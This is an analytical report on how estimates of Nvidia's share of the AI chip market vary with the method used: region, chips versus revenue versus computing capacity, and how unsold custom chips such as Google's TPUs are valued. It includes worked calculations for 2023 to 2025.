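Nvidia's share should be higher in training than in inference because its rivals sell more chips for inference. Cassell said that data centers use CPUs mainly for inference. AMD promoted its MI300X for inference at launch, and Microsoft used AMD GPUs to run its Copilot assistants. A buyer who only wants to run a trained model can choose a cheaper, less flexible chip.

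If companies divided their spending on GPUs and other accelerators evenly between training and inference, and used CPUs only for inference, Futurum's 2023 figures would give Nvidia 85 percent of the training market and 69 percent of the inference market. Its overall share would still be 75 percent. The even split is hypothetical, as is the assumption that Nvidia has the same share of accelerators in both uses. The gap between the two market shares is wider if AMD and the custom chip makers earn more from inference than from training.

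As inference becomes a larger part of spending, Nvidia's total share also moves toward its inference share, even if it loses no customers in training or inference. Gartner expected inference to favor custom chips in particular. Its *Forecast Analysis* (2024) assumed custom chips would rise from 30 percent of data center accelerators in 2023 to more than 50 percent by 2028. The 30 percent is probably a share of chips rather than of dollars, since Google's TPUs alone were 32 percent of the accelerators TechInsights counted in 2023.

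But Amazon designed Trainium for training, and Google trained its Gemini 3 model on TPUs, as Cailian Press noted. So an Nvidia share of close to 100 percent for training would be plausible only if the estimate counted just chips sold on the open market.

### China

The region an estimate covers can change Nvidia's share as much as the chips it counts. The market shares that news outlets quote from Bernstein, a broker, are for China only, although Bernstein also follows Nvidia's worldwide sales closely. In January 2026, *NVIDIA (NVDA): It's back to work for us* (Rasgon, Shaw and von Nemes, 2026) forecast data center revenue of $190.7 billion for the fiscal year then ending, 1.5 percent below the actual result.

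Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had 66 percent of China's AI chip market in 2024 and about 54 percent in 2025, and forecast 8 percent for 2026, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). The decline is mainly due to US export controls and the growth of Chinese suppliers, which Bernstein expects to meet around 80 percent of local demand, as Tom's Hardware reported. MarketScale's later *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse* puts Nvidia's 2025 share at about 40 percent, level with Huawei's.

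IDC, a market research firm, counted cards rather than revenue. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards that went to Chinese customers in 2025, or 55 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million, about half of them from Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

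IDC's 55 percent almost exactly matches Bernstein's earlier estimate for 2025, but this may be a coincidence because IDC measured share of units, not revenue. IDC's numbers are harder to reconcile with the later account. By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped 2.7 times as many cards as Huawei, so their revenue could be equal only if Huawei earned 2.7 times as much per card.

The estimates for 2024 agree more closely. Morgan Stanley put Chinese suppliers at 33 percent of their home market, which leaves 67 percent for all foreign companies, close to Bernstein's 66 percent for Nvidia alone. Index.vn reports Morgan Stanley's estimate of the market's size as $6 billion, but Nvidia's two-thirds of that would be $4 billion, and the company reported at least $17.1 billion of revenue from China that year, including gaming. The $6 billion makes more sense as the sales of Chinese suppliers alone, which would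 make the whole market about $18 billion and Nvidia's part about $12 billion.

If that reading is right, leaving China out of Omdia's 2024 total raises Nvidia's share from 83 to 86 percent. The effect is small because China was about 15 percent of the market.

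## How the share depends on the value given to chips that are not sold

Through 2025, Google and Amazon used their AI chips themselves or rented them out, so analysts have no sale price to add to the market total. They can't use the rental fee instead, because it also pays for buildings, electricity and staff. Yet each of these chips may replace one that Google or Amazon would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

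The simplest method is to count what the design partner earns. Broadcom reports its AI revenue to investors, so anyone can check the figure. But this method counts only what cloud companies pay outside firms for custom chips. It leaves out the design work that Google does itself and the profit Google would expect if it sold TPUs to others. The result also depends on how each company divides the work with its partners, so two equally powerful chips can add very different amounts to the market total. Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and Amazon's partners Marvell and Alchip reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

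Some analysts instead give chips that are not sold an imputed price, an estimate of what they would sell for. This gives a better idea of how much business Nvidia loses to custom chips, but nobody can observe the price, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgment.

Analysts can also measure share in chips or computing capacity instead of dollars. Counting chips treats a small inference chip as equal to Nvidia's best GPU. Measuring capacity corrects for that, at least in theory.

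### TechInsights' figures side by side

The TechInsights study that gave Nvidia 60 percent of accelerators by number in 2023 also valued Google's 2 million TPUs. CRN reported that TechInsights applied a "fair market price" after looking at Broadcom's custom chip revenue and at how Google uses TPUs. On that basis, Google was the third-largest supplier of data center processors, just behind Intel and ahead of AMD, and Nvidia had a little over half of the revenue. The study covered every type of data center processor, including CPUs that never run AI, so Nvidia's share here is not its share of AI accelerator revenue.

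The fair market price isn't public, but TechInsights' other figures imply an upper limit. The firm put Nvidia's 2023 data center GPU revenue at $36.2 billion. If that was more than half of the market, all other suppliers together had less than $36.2 billion. Google had slightly less than Intel, so it had less than half of the remainder, or at most about $18 billion, which is $9,000 per TPU. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid Broadcom about $2,700 to $3,400 for each of its main TPUs of that period, so TechInsights may have valued them at up to about three times what Google paid.

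If TPUs are valued at $18 billion and smaller suppliers are ignored, Nvidia had 67 percent of accelerator revenue in 2023. Its share rises to 90 percent if the TPUs are instead valued at $3.8 billion, which was Broadcom's entire AI revenue for fiscal 2023, including networking, according to Broadcom's *AVGO Q4 2024 Earnings Call*.

The count of 2 million TPUs may be too high. At Epoch AI's prices they would have cost Google at least $5.4 billion, well above Broadcom's AI revenue for the year. Epoch AI's quarterly data add up to only 1 million TPUs in 2023, or 1.4 million using the upper ends of its ranges.

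TechInsights has published four very different shares for Nvidia:

| What TechInsights counted | Year | Measure | Treatment of TPUs | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center GPUs | 2023 | Revenue and units | Excluded | 98% |
| AI chips, almost certainly including CPUs | Given as 2023, probably 2022 | Revenue | Little or no value | 65% |
| Data center accelerators | 2023 | Units | 2 million chips | 60% |
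| All data center processors | 2023 | Revenue | Fair market price | A little over 50% |

The two lower estimates of Nvidia's revenue share are hard to reconcile in their treatment of Google. The 65 percent estimate left almost no revenue for Google's TPUs, but the processor study ranked Google above AMD even though it counted all of AMD's server CPUs. If the 65 percent estimate had included TPUs at a market price, Nvidia's share would have been lower.

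### A worked example for 2024

Most of the figures needed to calculate Nvidia's share under each method are in company filings. The example uses Nvidia's compute revenue of $102.2 billion and AMD's accelerator revenue of about $5 billion. Broadcom (2024) reported $12.2 billion of AI revenue for the year ending 3 November 2024, but that includes networking as well as custom chips. Broadcom's managers have said that custom chips make up roughly 65 to 70 percent of AI revenue, from which Epoch AI estimates custom chip revenue of $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The example uses the midpoint, $8.25 billion.

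| What is counted, 2024 | Nvidia ($bn) | Rivals ($bn) | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 102.2 | 5.0 | 95% |
| GPUs and custom chips, at Broadcom's revenue | 102.2 | 13.3 | 89% |
| The same, custom chips at 1.6 times Broadcom's revenue | 102.2 | 18.2 | 85% |
| The same, at 2.3 times | 102.2 | 24.0 | 81% |
| The same, at 3 times | 102.2 | 29.8 | 77% |
| GPUs, custom chips and networking, at reported revenue | 115.2 | 17.2 | 87% |

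The multiples reflect different views of a fair price. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom keeps about 60 percent of the TPU's price as gross profit, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for about $2,500. At Nvidia's gross margin that year, 75 percent, the same chip would sell for $4,000, or 1.6 times as much.

The multiple of 2.3 comes from pricing TPUs by their computing capacity. Epoch AI's data for 2024 list 2.2 million TPUs, which cost Google about $7.9 billion and had the combined capacity of about 730,000 Nvidia H100s. At $25,000 each, that many H100s would have cost $18.2 billion. Outside buyers would probably have wanted a discount on a chip that doesn't run Nvidia's software, so 2.3 is more likely too high than too low. A multiple of three is close to the ceiling on TechInsights' price for 2023, and it looks high for 2024. A share between 81 and 89 percent is easier to defend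 than one of 77 percent.

Including networking lowers Nvidia's share from 89 to 87 percent because its lead over Broadcom is smaller in networking, where Nvidia earned $13.0 billion and Broadcom about $4 billion.

All of these shares are somewhat too high because the example leaves out several suppliers, the largest of which is Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 450,000 AI chips in 2024, and values them at $15,000 to $20,000 each, or $7 billion in total. Adding Huawei lowers the 89 percent share to 83 percent. Also adding Marvell and Alchip, which earned about $2 billion from custom chips by Morgan Stanley's estimate, would lower it to 82 percent. Much of Amazon's spending on Trainium would be counted through those two firms. Adding Intel would make almost no difference, because it missed its $500 million sales target for Gaudi.

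Nvidia's fiscal year also ended almost three months after Broadcom's. Both companies were growing fast, so the later period favors Nvidia.

### The same calculation for 2025

AMD's accelerator revenue is harder to establish for 2025 because the company's data center revenue, which was $16.6 billion according to HotHardware's *AMD Posts Record Revenue As Data Center AI Demand Surges 39%*, includes server CPUs. Epoch AI's estimates of accelerator revenue for the first three quarters add up to between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion. In the fourth quarter, AMD had $5.4 billion of data center revenue, including about $390 million from accelerators sold to China. If accelerators made up the same proportion of that quarter's data center revenue as Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter, the total for the year is between $6 billion and $8.3 billion, with a midpoint of about $7 billion.

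Channel Dive reported that Broadcom's AI revenue was $20 billion for the year that ended on 2 November 2025. Custom chips made up 65 percent of AI revenue in its third fiscal quarter, according to the call transcript published by VectorShift. If that share held for the whole year, revenue from custom chips would be $13 billion.

Nvidia's compute revenue was $162.4 billion, so its share of GPU revenue was about 96 percent, or 89 percent if Broadcom's custom chips are included. Even if all of AMD's data center revenue had come from accelerators, Nvidia would have had 91 percent of the GPU total.

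The share is 89 percent, the same as in 2024, because Broadcom's custom chip revenue and Nvidia's compute revenue grew at nearly the same rate, 58 and 59 percent. The annual figures may hide a change late in the year. Broadcom's custom chip business more than doubled from a year earlier in the quarter that ended in early November, according to the transcript 業績會第一現場 published in *博通2025財年Q4業績直播*. Broadcom also forecast that its total AI revenue would double to $8.2 billion in the following quarter. Replacing Broadcom's first quarter of fiscal 2025 with that forecast aligns its year with Nvidia's and lowers Nvidia's share to 88 percent.

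Some TPUs will soon have a sale price. The AI company Anthropic ordered $10 billion of TPU racks from Broadcom in one quarter of 2025 and another $11 billion in the next, with the second order due for delivery in late 2026. But Broadcom is selling complete systems, so dividing the order value by the number of chips would overstate the price of a TPU, as it would for Nvidia's racks.

### How Epoch AI measures capacity

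Epoch AI mainly measures computing capacity, which it expresses in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. To convert another chip to H100-equivalents, it divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the H100's maximum. A TPU v7, Google's newest chip in the data, can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

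Epoch AI first has to estimate how many chips each company shipped, and the method depends on what the company discloses.

The estimate for Nvidia starts with quarterly compute revenue and removes a small amount for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among GPU models, based mostly on what Nvidia says on its earnings calls about sales, and divides the revenue for each model by an estimated price. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, that price was between $25,000 and $32,000 in 2024.

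Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent too low, perhaps because the model's prices are slightly too high or because it assigns too much revenue to the older chips.

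To estimate Google's spending, Epoch AI subtracts what other customers paid from Broadcom's custom chip revenue. Meta, the only other major customer in 2024, spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Nobody publishes TPU prices, so Epoch AI estimates them by adding Broadcom's estimated profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. Dividing Google's spending by those prices gives the number of chips. The evidence is weakest on the mix of TPU versions, for which Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. A wrong mix would change the count considerably, since a v7 costs more than four times as much as a v5e.

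Amazon's chips were the hardest to estimate until the company published a figure. In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million, based on satellite images of Amazon's data centers, company statements and assumptions about how many of the chips were elsewhere. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, which removes 1.1 million chips from its count. They amount to about 700,000 H100-equivalents out of a worldwide total of roughly 20 million, so removing them raises Nvidia's share by about two percentage points.

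According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the first edition of the data dates from 8 January 2026 and put worldwide capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had about 65 percent of cumulative capacity at the end of 2025 and Google had 18 percent. These shares cover all chips shipped since the data begin, in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Epoch AI leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and several startups' chips, which it thinks make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Including them would lower Nvidia's share by at most about six points.

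### Why Nvidia's revenue share is higher

Epoch AI's data for 2023 give three different shares for the same chips, even with only Nvidia and Google in the comparison:

| Measure, 2023 | Nvidia | Google | Nvidia's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.29 million | 1.02 million | 56% |
| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | 1.10 million | 0.19 million | 85% |
| Cost to the buyer | $29.2bn | $2.9bn | 91% |

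Epoch AI counts far fewer Nvidia chips than TechInsights' 3.8 million because it tracks only the flagship models. Nvidia's share is lowest when measured by number of chips, because most of Google's TPUs that year were small v5e chips, each with about a fifth of an H100's capacity.

Nvidia's share of cost is higher than its share of capacity because its customers pay more for the same capacity. The gap has widened with newer TPUs:

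| Chip | Price | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

If Google spends $100 million on H100s, Nvidia's revenue rises by $100 million and Google gets 4,000 H100-equivalents. The same amount spent on v6e TPUs gets Google almost 23,000. If TPUs are valued at what Broadcom earns from them, the two purchases count equally in a revenue share, but the TPUs count almost six times as much in a capacity share.

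The prices aren't entirely comparable. Nvidia's price covers its design work and profit, while the TPU price covers only what Google pays Broadcom. Google's and Amazon's own chip designers are an extra cost.

### Limits of peak performance

Real workloads often get less than a chip's theoretical peak performance. Chips also differ in how much memory they have, how fast they can move data and how reliable their software is. One H100-equivalent of AMD chips may therefore do more or less useful work than one H100-equivalent of TPUs, depending on the task. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where the number of calculations is usually the main constraint, and less accurate for inference.

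A chip's capacity is also a poor predictor of its price. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls on China, has 15 percent of an H100's capacity but sold for about $12,000. Chinese buyers therefore paid around $80,000 per H100-equivalent, more than three times the price of an H100, because they couldn't legally buy the better chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped nearly a million H20s in 2024. They brought in more than $11 billion, over 10 percent of Nvidia's compute revenue, but added only about 144,000 H100-equivalents.
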